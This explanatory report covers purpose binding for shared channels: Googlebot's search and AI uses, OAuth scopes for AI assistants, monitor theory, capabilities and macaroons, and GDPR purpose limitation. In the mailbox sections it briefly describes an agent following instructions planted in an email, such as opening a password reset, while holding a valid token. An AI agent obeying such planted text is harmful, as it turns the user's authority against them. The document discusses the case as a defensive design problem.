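# Purpose binding when one data pipeline or permission serves many uses

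## What purpose binding means and why shared channels make it hard

Purpose binding means using data, or a permission, only for the purpose for which someone gave it. For example, if a patient gives a clinic a phone number for confirming appointments, the clinic may not pass it to an insurer's sales team, even though the clinic obtained it properly. Law, technical measures, or both can enforce this limit.

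Purpose binding is most firmly established in data protection law. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2014) defines it as a ban on processing personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one, and a requirement to specify a legitimate purpose before collecting the data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls the same rule purpose limitation. An organisation may still use the data for a new purpose if that purpose is close enough to the original one, or if there is a further legal basis such as the person's consent. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) describes the aim as containing risk, because limiting the lawful uses of stored data limits the ways it can harm the person it describes. According to *Privacy and Data Protection by Design*, the principle was unknown in many countries outside Europe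 in 2014, and those countries encouraged organisations to use data for several purposes.

### Access control and purpose binding

Access control governs who may obtain data, while purpose binding governs what the recipient may do with it afterwards. *Distributed Usage Control* (Pretschner, Hilty and Basin, 2006) separates conditions by when they apply. A "provision" is a condition on the past or present, such as the requester having the right role or having already signed an agreement. A computer can check every provision before it releases the data. An "obligation" is a condition on the future, and one of the paper's examples is the purpose rule itself, that the recipient must not process the data for any purpose other than p. Nobody can check this at release, because the recipient has not used the data yet. *Mechanisms for Usage Control*, by Pretschner, Hilty and colleagues, therefore describes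 usage control as a generalisation of access control that also covers how recipients use data after release.

An access check can also take purpose into account. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) traces this approach back to Byun and colleagues, who in 2005 arranged purposes in a hierarchy and authorised each user for particular ones. A hospital database built that way could open a record for treatment and refuse it for marketing. But the check covers only the purpose attached to the request, not what a doctor later does with the record.

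### One crawler, several uses

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, following links from one page to the next. Search engines use crawlers to build an index, the catalogue they use to answer queries. A website's owner can post instructions to crawlers in a text file named robots.txt. *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, sets out the file's format as an internet standard. Each group of rules starts with a crawler's name and then lists the paths on the site that it may or may not fetch.

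A newspaper can use robots.txt to keep a given crawler out of its archive, but not to admit that crawler for indexing and refuse it for AI, because the format has fields for the crawler's name and the path but none for the use. The standard recommends that the identification string a crawler sends describe its purpose, but this only informs the site. The file's rules similarly only inform the crawler. They "are not a form of access authorization", and the file cannot block a crawler that ignores them. Gary Illyes of Google, who co-wrote the standard, discussed the format's limits again in October 2026. Southern (2026), in *Google's Illyes*, reported Google's position that robots.txt covers crawling and leaves open how anyone uses the content.

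This matters mainly because a crawler can have more than one use. If each had only one, a site could refuse that use by refusing the crawler by name. *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a consultation paper published in January 2026 by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), lists the many uses of Googlebot, Google's main crawler. Googlebot obtains content for ordinary search listings and for AI features inside search, such as the generated answers called AI Overviews. Google also uses the same content for products outside search, such as the Gemini assistant, and to develop the models behind all of these.

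Training and grounding are two different AI uses of content. Training uses content to set or adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and includes fine-tuning, a later round of adjustment. Grounding fetches content when someone asks a question, so that the model can base its answer on that content. A publisher might reasonably accept one and refuse the other. Many respondents to the consultation wanted separate controls for this reason, according to the CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (June 2026).

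The first running example is a news site that must admit one crawler for both a search index and AI features. Google has loosened this arrangement somewhat. A site can list the name Google-Extended in robots.txt to refuse Gemini training and grounding, but this does not affect AI Overviews (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Google-Extended*). In June 2026, Google announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that it was testing a further setting, which keeps a site out of the AI features in search without affecting its ranking elsewhere. By the end of August, that setting was rolling out to site owners worldwide (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control*). In both cases, Googlebot still fetches the pages, and the settings control what Google does with them afterwards.

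### A mailbox opened for one invoice

In the second running example, a user gives an AI assistant permission to access an entire mailbox so that it can find one invoice.

An assistant of this kind is an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out. It acts by calling tools, which are functions such as "search mail" or "send message". *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent reasons over retrieved content and tool output, then uses the result to take further actions.

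The agent must give the mail server proof that it is allowed access. People once typed their password into the outside application, so they could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. The IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021) lists this weakness among its reasons for a different approach. Under OAuth, the usual standard for granting such access, the user approves a request and the application receives an access token, a credential with a limited lifetime and a scope. The scope is a label that specifies which operations the holder may perform.

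The broadest Gmail scope in Google's documentation lets an application read, compose, send and permanently delete all of a user's mail. Google asks developers to request it only if they need to delete mail permanently, and offers narrower scopes, including a read-only one. In the invoice example, read-only access is an improvement because the assistant can no longer delete anything, but it can still read every message in the account, including the medical letters and password resets. None of the restricted Gmail scopes on Google's list limits access to a single message, or to a particular reason for reading it. Some scopes for Gmail add-ons come a little closer because they apply only while the add-on is running.

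*Beyond OAuth* (2026) illustrates the gap with a payment. A scope can permit an agent to call a transfer function but cannot restrict the call to a transfer of $100 to Bob. The usual token is also a bearer token, so the server accepts it from anyone who holds it, without further proof of identity or intent. If a message in the mailbox contains planted instructions and the agent follows them, its requests still carry a valid token. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that holds authority for one purpose and is led by someone else to use it for another.

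### What the two cases have in common

The crawler and the token are both channels, single routes through which a giver grants a holder access. A dataset or a consent form can also be a channel. Purpose binding becomes hard when the giver can only open or shut the whole channel.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, ran into this problem when it began sorting crawlers into Search, Agent and Training categories. A crawler with several uses fits more than one category, so the default settings for 15 September 2026 could block Googlebot on sites that had chosen to block training, according to Southern (2026) in *Cloudflare’s AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot*. On a smaller scale, a user of the automation tool n8n wanted to connect Gmail with read-only access but got an error unless they granted every permission it requested. A reply in the forum thread *How to set Gmail OAuth for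 ONLY READ?* attributed the error to n8n's built-in connection, which also requested permission to modify and compose mail. Users could avoid this by setting up a custom credential.

An all-or-nothing channel does harm mainly when the giver can't comfortably shut it, as is the case for publishers. The CMA found that Google Search supplied 37% of online referrals in a sample of news and press publishers, more than all other third-party sources combined, and concluded that publishers had no realistic option but to allow crawling. The mailbox owner is under milder pressure, because refusing means losing the assistant's help, but looking for an invoice by hand is still possible, if tedious.

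The holder needs almost no new access for the second use. Training a model is expensive, but Google already has the pages. The CMA saw this as a competitive advantage because Google can draw on content for AI answers in a way its rivals cannot match. Similarly, the assistant with a mailbox token can read the other messages by making more of the same calls it made to find the invoice.

These conditions produce bundled consent, where a single yes or no covers several purposes and refusing one means losing another. A yes is then poor evidence of which purposes the giver wanted. For example, a publisher that admits Googlebot has shown that it wants to appear in search results, but we don't know whether it wants its pages used for training.

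Over time, shared channels also invite function creep, the gradual use of a system or dataset for purposes beyond the one that justified it. Writers on technology use the phrase constantly, yet Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines it as a change in what a data-processing system is properly there to do, one that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". Each step looks like a modest extension of the last, so nobody stops to decide on it, but together the steps change what the system is for. Search fits this pattern fairly well, since a short extract under a link helps a reader decide whether to click, while a summary generated from the same page may make the click unnecessary. Koops argues that people who call something function creep are claiming that an apparently smooth development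 contains a break, and are demanding the debate that did not take place.

An essay from the AI Now Institute objects that Koops's definition treats function creep as a departure from how systems normally work. The essay argues that the capacity to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, and that people should expect repurposing from the start. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Koops is defining a kind of change and the essay is estimating how common it is. The estimate matters more for purpose binding, because if repurposing is normal, a safeguard that depends on someone noticing a change will usually come late.

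Function creep requires a series of small extensions. For instance, an assistant might go from finding invoices to tracking spending to recommending loans, all under the original token. An assistant that opens one message more than its task requires has exceeded that task, but this single misuse is not function creep.

### Where data and permissions part ways

Once data has been copied, it can be used for a second purpose without its supplier knowing. In Pretschner and colleagues' model, a party learns about another's internal operations only from the messages it receives. When Google trains a model on a stored article, the publisher's server receives no message. Publishers can notice grounding more easily because the AI features in Google's search link to websites, but the CMA found that they had limited sight of how their content was used there too.

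Many of an agent's actions, by contrast, require a call to a server. When an agent tries to send or delete a message, software there can check the call against a rule, and often against a written task, before anything happens. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) builds on this kind of check. Security engineers have held since Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 work that each user or program should have only the access its task requires. Organisations settled for access by job role because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every task. An agent receives its task as text, so software can work out which of its standing permissions each new task requires and remove the rest, which is called task-bound authorization.

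The mailbox and publisher cases differ less than this contrast suggests. A request for message 4,012 looks the same to the mail server whether the agent is looking for the invoice or following a stranger's instructions. Once the agent has read the message, the company behind the assistant has a copy that it could store or train on without making another call to Gmail, which puts the mailbox owner in the same position as the publisher.

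### Four points of enforcement

There are four points at which somebody can try to hold a shared channel to its purpose.

| Point | Mechanism | News site | Mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| At collection | Separate channels | One crawler for search, another for AI | An account that receives only invoices |
| At the grant | Narrower permissions | A licence to index that excludes training | A token that opens only the invoice |
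| At use | Checks inside the holder's systems | Google leaves opted-out pages out of AI answers | The assistant's software blocks mail content from reaching other tasks |
| Afterwards | Audit and sanction | A regulator examines compliance reports | The user reads the log and revokes the token |

Separate channels allow separate permissions for each use. The CMA noted that if Google ran a crawler for each purpose, publishers could withhold consent to particular uses at the point of crawling. It nevertheless chose controls inside Google's systems, which it judged materially cheaper. Separate crawlers also don't restrict how pages are used after collection, so an operator could still train on pages collected by its search crawler.

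Narrower grants offer a firmer guarantee, but it covers less. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it is. It could still misuse the credentials its task requires, such as the mail access it needs to find an invoice. The limits also have to survive delegation. *Overlaying Governance* describes a coding agent that hands a job to a ticketing agent on a developer's behalf, which requires several nested tokens. Attenuation lets an agent pass on a permission with added limits that the receiver cannot remove.

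Checks made when data are used have to follow the data as they move. Information-flow control, for example, labels data and checks every place they move to, not only who first reads them. Whether an outsider can rely on such checks depends on the kind of obligation involved. Pretschner and colleagues call an obligation controllable if the provider can make sure that the recipient's system performs only permitted operations, typically because that system runs software the provider trusts. Other obligations are only observable, meaning that the provider cannot prevent violations but can detect them through audits and impose sanctions, much as police use cameras and fines against drivers who run red lights.

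When a provider cannot observe whether a recipient meets an obligation, it can look for a weaker obligation that it can observe. For example, outsiders cannot easily confirm that a company has erased a file, but they may be able to confirm from a log that it ran the delete command. Pretschner and colleagues require that any breach of the substitute also be a breach of the original. This protects the recipient from false accusations but misses some real violations, such as keeping a second copy of the file. If the provider can observe neither the obligation nor a substitute, it must rely on trust, and can do little more than obtain a commitment and perhaps send a reminder. A promise not to train on stored pages is one such obligation unless someone can inspect the training systems.

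## Formal theory: when a purpose restriction can be checked

A purpose rule can be hard to check even when every action is recorded. Security theory explains why and shows what software can check instead.

### What a monitor can stop

A monitor is software that watches another program step by step and halts it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and an operating system's file permission checks work this way. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce, given that it observes only the current run and cannot look ahead.

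Such a rule must meet three conditions. Whether a run obeys the rule must depend only on that run, not on what the program might have done in others. Once a run breaks the rule, later steps must not be able to undo the violation, because the program could stop before reaching them. Every violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens.

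One of Schneider's examples bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether a read has happened and block every send after that. A monitor can also check ordinary access control, since the violation is the forbidden operation itself. It can't check a promise that nobody will wait forever for a resource, because any wait might still end, but it can check a maximum wait of 30 seconds.

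These monitors can enforce only safety properties, and they cannot enforce all of them. Basin and colleagues (2012) later refined the analysis by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. This distinction matters for rules with deadlines, because a monitor can observe time passing but cannot prevent it.

Suppose a rule allows hospital staff to open records only for treatment. The log shows that a nurse opened record 52 at 14:10, but the entry would look the same if the nurse were curious about a neighbour. Whether the nurse followed the rule depends on the nurse's plan, including what the nurse would have done had the patient been someone else, and a single run doesn't contain that information. *Privacy through Accountability* describes an algorithm that checks audit logs against formal versions of privacy rules. The algorithm checks conditions about timing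 automatically, but someone has to check those about purposes and beliefs by other means.

A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that implies the intended one. The ban on sending after reading keeps file contents from leaking, but it also blocks harmless messages. Schneider points to the extreme case, a rule that permits no runs.

### Purpose as a plan

Earlier methods for enforcing purpose rules relied on someone having already labelled each action with its purpose. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) instead defines an action as being for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. An auditor can't observe the plan, so the method is to check whether someone who cared only about that purpose could have acted this way.

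To answer, the auditor builds a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices with uncertain results. It lists the possible states of affairs, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Each action also gets a score for how well it serves the purpose. Later scores count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The value of following plan σ from state s is

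V(σ, s) = r(s, σ(s)) + γ · Σ t(s, σ(s))(s′) · V(σ, s′)

Here σ(s) is the action the plan picks in state s, r is that action's score, and t gives the probability of each next state s′. A plan's value in a state is the immediate score plus the discounted average value of the next state. The auditor's program finds the plans with the highest value and checks whether any of them could have produced the log. If none could, the person was not acting for that purpose.

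In an invented example without discounting, a correct diagnosis is worth 10 and running a medical test subtracts 1. If the test raises the chance of a correct diagnosis from 0.6 to 0.9, testing yields 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, against 6 without it, so a doctor who cared only about treatment would order the test. If the doctor is already fairly sure and the test raises the chance only from 0.85 to 0.9, testing still yields 8, but skipping it yields 8.5. Under a rule that allows tests only for treatment, finding this second test in a log reveals a violation. With these values, the test is consistent with the treatment purpose whenever it raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by more than 0.1.

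Next, suppose the laboratory adds every tested patient to a mailing list, which is worth 3 to its marketing after costs. Testing is then optimal for marketing whether or not it helps the diagnosis. In the original case, where testing yields 8 and the alternative yields 6, testing is also optimal for treatment. Both motives produce the same log, so the auditor cannot tell which one led to the test.

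Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability". Their example is a physician who sends X-rays to a private practice that the physician owns. Nine times out of ten, the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis. Sending it in those cases delays the diagnosis and so lowers the plan's value, and the audit reports a violation. When the X-ray is unclear, sending it is the best plan for treatment, so the audit finds no violation even if the physician only wanted the fee. Pointless actions after the diagnosis don't change a plan's value, so the researchers also exclude a plan if an equally good one does the same things but stops sooner.

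What an auditor can prove also depends on the wording of the rule. For the test and the mailing list, the possibilities are:

| Is testing optimal for treatment? | Is it optimal for marketing? | Rule: "only for treatment" | Rule: "not for marketing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Undecided | Obeyed |
| Yes | Yes | Undecided | Undecided |
| No | Yes | Broken | Undecided, but worth investigating |
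| No | No | Broken | Obeyed |

An auditor can prove that someone violated an "only for" rule but can almost never prove that they complied, because they could always have had another motive that the auditor hasn't modelled. With a "not for" rule, the auditor can prove compliance but almost never a violation.

The definition matches ordinary usage fairly well. In an online survey, 187 people read four versions of a story in which a hospital case worker shares a patient's record with a specialist, under a policy that allows sharing only for treatment. When the case worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the policy. When the plan was to cut costs but the treatment happened to work, 71% said the case worker had broken it, and 24% disagreed. The researchers acknowledge that stating the case worker's plan outright in the story may have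 led people to think in terms of plans.

Applying the definition is harder because the auditor needs a model of everything the person could have done, and people don't reliably find the best plan. A doctor who wanted to help but picked the second-best test would look like a violator. Audits can also be slow. On a small laptop of the time, an audit of a model with 1,088 states took up to 27 seconds, and one with 16,250 states took up to 70 minutes.

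The method also considers one purpose at a time, while a shared channel serves several. An earlier report, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011), discusses a traveller from Philadelphia with a business meeting in New York and a lecture in Washington. The traveller would drive to either event alone but has to fly to make both. One could ask, for each flight, whether the traveller would have taken it without the other event. Since the traveller would not have, each flight serves both purposes by this test, and the fare to New York would seem chargeable to the lecture in Washington. The researchers find this counterintuitive and leave the problem open.

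Googlebot's visits to a news site are at least as hard to classify. Google would have reason to make nearly every fetch for search alone, so a server log can't show whether it also wanted the page for AI, just as the hospital's log couldn't show the physician's interest in the fee.

In principle a monitor could run the same check before each action, enforcing the substitute rule "do only what someone treating the patient would do". If the model is right and people plan well, any action that breaks the substitute rule also breaks the original, which is what Pretschner and colleagues require of substitutes. But the substitute rule still allows people to do the right thing for the wrong reason. That may be tolerable for a medical test, which helps the patient either way, but it is less so for copied data, which someone with the wrong reason can later put to another use.

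### Letting the requester declare the purpose

A database can hardly solve a planning problem for every query. Purpose-based access control requires less computation because the requester supplies the purpose. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2004) describes the model in detail, and Byun and Li (2008) published a journal article under the same title.

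Purposes form a tree. In the 2004 example, "general purpose" is at the top, with administration, purchase, shipping and marketing below it, and marketing divides into direct and third-party marketing. Each piece of data has a list of allowed purposes and a list of prohibited ones, which together make up its intended purpose. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it in the tree. Prohibiting one also prohibits everything below and above it, and prohibitions override permissions. Each query includes an access purpose, as in "SELECT name FROM customer FOR marketing", which the database compares with the two lists.

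Suppose a customer allows every use except third-party marketing. Queries for administration and direct marketing succeed, but a query for "marketing" fails because it could include marketing by third parties. The check is quick because the database stores purposes as strings of bits and compares them with only two simple operations. A company can attach purposes to a whole table, a column, a row or a single cell, so two customers can make different choices about the same field.

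The weakness of this method is that users declare their own purpose, so an analyst who wants names for a mailing list can type "FOR shipping". Byun and colleagues concede that the method "requires complete trust on the users" and discuss two alternatives. A company could register each application under one purpose, but this fails for complex applications that use data for several purposes, which is the shared-channel problem again. Or the system could infer the purpose from context, for instance when a shipping clerk looks up an address during working hours. *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) developed that idea by verifying the purpose from attributes of the user and the situation.

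Context makes a crude lie about purpose harder, but a shipping clerk can still look up a former partner's address during working hours. Tschantz and colleagues note that matching purposes to job roles suits a hospital that lets physicians open any record in an emergency, but cannot make the finer distinctions that hospitals draw when they audit those physicians later. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) attributes the underlying problem to most systems treating a purpose as an identifier with no meaning attached. Its framework adds a check on whether the user can achieve the stated purpose, which would catch some false declarations.

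### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse its authority without being malicious. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, was stored in a directory called SYSX. Because the compiler kept usage statistics in a file there, the operating system let it write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

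Every step passed its access check, and the obvious repairs don't work well. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate reasons to write there. It could carry a list of sensitive files, but someone would have to update the list whenever a new one appeared. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It was supposed to use its own permission for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output, but "had no way of expressing these intents". Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two sources.

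Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give the compiler another for the output file. A user who may not write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give. Each permission is tied to the task that requires it, so the compiler cannot accidentally use its own authority to write to a file the user names. A dishonest program could still misuse a capability that it properly holds.

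For the mailbox, this would mean giving the assistant a reference to the invoice and nothing else. If someone planted instructions in that message to open a password reset, the assistant would have no means of following them. But the user asked the assistant to find the invoice, and no one can give it a reference to a message before it has been located. The permission therefore has to be somewhat wider than the task, which leaves the question of how to narrow it with conditions.

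### Narrowing a token in three steps

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a token that its holder can narrow without going back to the service that issued it. Each restriction is a caveat, a condition that the service checks against every request. Suppose a mail server issued such tokens and the mailbox owner held one for the whole account. Before giving it to the assistant, the owner's software could add three caveats:

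1. "Sender = supplier", so that the token opens only the supplier's messages.
2. "Operation = read", so that the assistant cannot send or delete anything.
3. "Time before 17:00", so that the token stops working at the end of the day.

The assistant can't take these off again because of how the software signs the token. It uses HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key, or work backwards from the code to the key. The server starts with a secret key K, and each caveat then uses the previous code as its key:

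```
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "sender = supplier")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time before 17:00")
```

The finished token contains the identifier, the three caveats and only the last code, s3. To drop the time limit, the assistant would need s2, which it cannot recover from s3. The server holds K, so it can recompute the whole chain and reject an altered token. The assistant can attenuate the token by adding a fourth caveat before passing it to a helper program. Birgisson and colleagues use the same construction to narrow a token for a storage service, first to certain blocks of data and then to read-only access to those blocks.

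The Macaroons abstract describes caveats that limit "when, where, by who, and for what purpose" a service accepts requests. A server can check the time, the network address or the requested object against a caveat because these are facts about the request. To check a caveat reading "purpose = find invoice", it would have to rely on the assistant's own declaration, as in the database model. Macaroons also allow a caveat that requires fresh proof from a third party, such as an auditing service that has approved the request. That service could compare the request with the user's task, but it would have to judge the purpose itself.

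Another practical limit is that only the issuing service can verify one of these tokens, because verification requires that service's secret key. Madden (2024) also listed the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons, but noted that they can carry ordinary OAuth scopes as caveats. Agent developers have started to build on attenuation and capabilities, and the results depend heavily on who writes the restrictions.

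### Following data after release

Access checks, capabilities and caveats apply before data reaches the recipient, and information-flow control restricts how the data is used after that. Tschantz and colleagues describe a version by Hayati and Abadi, built on Jif, an extension of Java. A programmer labels each input with the purposes the policy allows, and each unit of code with the purpose it serves. If an address labelled for shipping can reach code labelled for marketing, the program won't compile.

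This covers values computed from the address as well as copies of it, and it can also cover indirect leaks. A program that shows a certain advertisement only to people with a cancer diagnosis reveals the diagnosis, even if it never copies the word. Schneider showed that a monitor watching single runs cannot exactly enforce a rule against such leaks, because whether the advertisement reveals the diagnosis depends on what the program would have shown somebody without it, in another run. The monitor would have to enforce a stricter rule and block some harmless output. A compiler can do more because it examines the program's text, which covers all possible runs.

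The guarantee depends on the labels being correct. Somebody has to decide that a piece of code is "for shipping", and the compiler doesn't verify that decision, much as the database doesn't verify the analyst's declaration. The method also ignores context, as Tschantz and colleagues point out, so it treats a flow from one label to another the same way every time. And it covers only code that passes through the checker, so it doesn't control how a table is used after an employee exports it to a spreadsheet.

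Strict labels also spread too far. A monthly patient count derived from treatment records would inherit their label, so the hospital could not print it in an annual report. Practical systems therefore permit declassification, the deliberate removal of a label at an approved point. Someone has to judge that a count of 4,000 patients reveals nothing that matters about any one of them, whereas a count of one might. The flow rules can ensure that data leaves only through approved points, but people have to decide which points to approve. Whoever controls declassification can therefore use the data for new purposes.

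### Replacing a purpose rule with an access rule

Because motives are so hard to establish, Tschantz and colleagues conclude in their 2011 report that an organisation may do better to forbid situations where the wrong motive could influence a decision. For example, a hospital can bar physicians from referring patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion first. Software can check who owns a practice without evidence of why a physician chose it. The researchers suggest that purpose may work best as guidance for writing such operational rules.

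Their 2012 paper shows how to derive one from a model of physicians who can either read records in a regional exchange or spend the time studying medicine. When a physician had a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing a typical patient, reading that patient's record counted as treatment only if it improved the patient's care about 9,700 times as much as general study improved everyone's. An administrator could then tell physicians to open a record only if the patient is much more likely than average to seek care.

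Separate channels and narrow permissions both replace a rule about purpose with a rule about access. If each purpose had its own crawler, and the crawlers identified themselves truthfully, a publisher's server could refuse every request from the training crawler. If a token covers only the supplier's messages, the mail server can enforce "don't read my medical letters" by refusing the request. Both access rules are safety properties, so a monitor can check them without knowing why a request was made.

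As Schneider described, a stricter rule also stops some legitimate actions. A ban on self-referral will sometimes block the best specialist for the patient, and the invoice token fails if the supplier has changed its email address. These problems seem acceptable when someone can grant an exception quickly, but less so when the narrow rule breaks every third task and users go back to granting everything.

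Reuse after access is harder to check, and the exchange gives the original giver little ability to do so. The publisher's server can control only the fetch, and any training on the stored page happens later, on machines the server doesn't monitor. Once data has been copied, narrow permissions limit only how much of it the recipient can reuse.

Inside the recipient's systems, though, reuse usually begins with another access. A training job, for example, has to read the stored pages. If the company keeps search pages apart from training pages, or labels them, its own monitor can refuse that read. The 'purpose' restriction can therefore be enforced inside the company too, wherever data moves between systems with different purposes. But the company that wants the second use also operates the monitor and approves the exceptions, so outsiders have to trust it or send in an auditor.

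Even without an auditor, an outsider can sometimes infer reuse from behaviour. Tschantz, Datta and Wing's poster *Formalizing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* describes a website that promises not to use gender for marketing. The site has one advertisement that works best on women, another that works best on men, and a third that works reasonably well on both. If it ignored gender, it would show the third, so showing either of the others exposes a violation, but showing the third would not show whether it had kept its promise. To apply this test to an AI model, a publisher would have to work out how the model would have answered without the publisher's pages, and for most questions other sites would have supplied much the same facts.

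## Statutes and judgments: purpose limitation and bundled consent in European law

An auditor with only a log usually can't tell why someone used a piece of data. The GDPR avoids part of this difficulty by requiring a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to name its purposes by the time it collects the data. If someone later challenges a use, the controller has to prove that the use was lawful.

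### From a census to Article 5

Purpose limitation owes much to a German census case. In December 1983 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down parts of a law that would have let local authorities use people's census answers to correct population registers. Answers that people had to give for statistics could then have affected them personally. The court held that a legislature that compels people to give information must define precisely what the information is for. It relaxed this requirement for statistics, because nobody can list in advance every question a census will help to answer, but it required strict separation between the statisticians and the rest of the administration.

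The EU adopted a purpose rule in its 1995 Data Protection Directive and kept it in the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which has applied since May 2018. Article 5(1)(b) of the Regulation requires that data be collected for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bans later processing that is incompatible with them.

In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained the first half of the principle, which requires purposes to be specified, explicit and legitimate. A purpose is specified if the controller has identified it by the time of collection, and explicit if the controller states it clearly. It is legitimate if processing for that purpose can rely on one of the grounds the GDPR allows. These include the person's consent, the need to perform a contract with that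 person, and the controller's "legitimate interests", provided that the person's own interests don't outweigh them.

Suppose a shop collects phone numbers "to improve our services". It could describe a delivery update, a sales call and a credit check as improvements. The Court held in *Digi* that the question of compatibility arises only if the new purpose differs from the original one. If the original wording covers every later use, the compatibility requirement never applies.

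### The compatibility test

When the purposes do differ, Article 6(4) lists five factors for the controller to consider:

1. The link between the original purposes and the new one.
2. The context in which the controller collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned.
3. The nature of the data, in particular whether they include sensitive categories, such as health, or criminal records.
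4. The possible consequences for those people.
5. Safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.

The list is open-ended, and the factors carry no fixed weights. In *Digi*, the Court said the factors all reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes, and for later uses that match what people could legitimately expect. In his commentary *Principles Relating to Processing*, the lawyer Thomas Helbing assesses those expectations as of the time of collection. On that view, a company can't make a new use compatible by announcing it later and waiting for customers to get used to it.

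A controller can skip the test if the person consents to the new purpose. The controller can also skip it if an EU or national law provides for the new use and is a necessary and proportionate way to pursue an aim such as national security or the prosecution of crime.

Passing the compatibility test doesn't make an unlawful collection lawful. It is less clear whether a compatible use needs its own legal ground. According to Recital 50, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, the ground that allowed the collection is enough. Yet the Court stated in *Digi* that any processing must satisfy one of the conditions in Article 6, and Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* stresses that the compatibility test is not one of those conditions. A careful controller would therefore check that it also has a ground for the new use.

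### A test database that nobody deleted

After a server failure in April 2018, the Hungarian internet and television provider Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but kept the copy for nearly 18 months. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker" accessed the data of around 322,000 people and sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. Digi rewarded the hacker, deleted the copy and reported the breach. The Hungarian data protection authority fined it 100 million forints, about €248,000. According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the authority found that the failure to delete the copy had directly allowed the breach.

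In court, Digi argued that the copy served the same purpose as before, because it kept subscribers' data accessible until the errors were fixed. The authority argued that testing was a new purpose. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that copying data into a second database counts as further processing, even within one company. It then told the Hungarian court to compare testing with the original purpose of concluding and carrying out subscription contracts.

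The Court found a specific link between the two purposes, because errors in the subscriber database could disrupt the service customers had signed up for. Customers could expect such repairs, and nothing in the case file suggested that the data were sensitive or that the tests had harmed anyone. The Court left the final assessment to the Hungarian judges, but its reasoning clearly suggests that the purposes were compatible.

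A separate principle, storage limitation, bars controllers from keeping identifiable data longer than their purposes require, and it applied to Digi's keeping of the copy. Digi argued that it had forgotten to delete the database, but the Court held this irrelevant. The copy could therefore be lawful in April 2018 and become unlawful a few months later, although Digi had done nothing further with it.

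In August 2026, Austria's Supreme Court ruled on a case with a much wider gap between purposes. Address publishers had collected data for postal advertising and sold it to CRIF, a credit agency, which used it to rate people's creditworthiness. The court held that this breached purpose limitation, according to noyb's *Oberster Gerichtshof*. noyb, an Austrian privacy group, is suing CRIF in a separate case, so it has a stake in how people read the ruling. Still, the result follows easily from the factors. Advertising and credit rating have little to do with each other, and a bad rating can prevent someone from getting a loan, which is far more serious than receiving an unwanted leaflet.

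### Worked example: support tickets and fraud

Most reuse falls somewhere between Digi's repairs and CRIF's ratings. For example, an online shop might have collected support tickets to answer customers and now want to use them to detect fraud, because some people seem to claim refunds for parcels that arrived. Whether purpose limitation allows this depends on exactly what the shop does, so the table compares a narrow plan with a broad one.

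| Factor | Narrow plan: look for repeated "parcel never arrived" claims | Broad plan: score the honesty of every message and sell the scores to a credit agency |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Close, since support staff already decide on refunds | Weak, since a request for help says little about repaying a loan |
| Context | Someone who claims a refund can expect a check | Nobody expects a complaint to affect their credit |
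| Nature of the data | Order numbers, dates and amounts | Free text, which may mention an illness or a divorce |
| Consequences | A member of staff looks at the claim, and the refund may take longer | The customer may lose a loan because of a guess |
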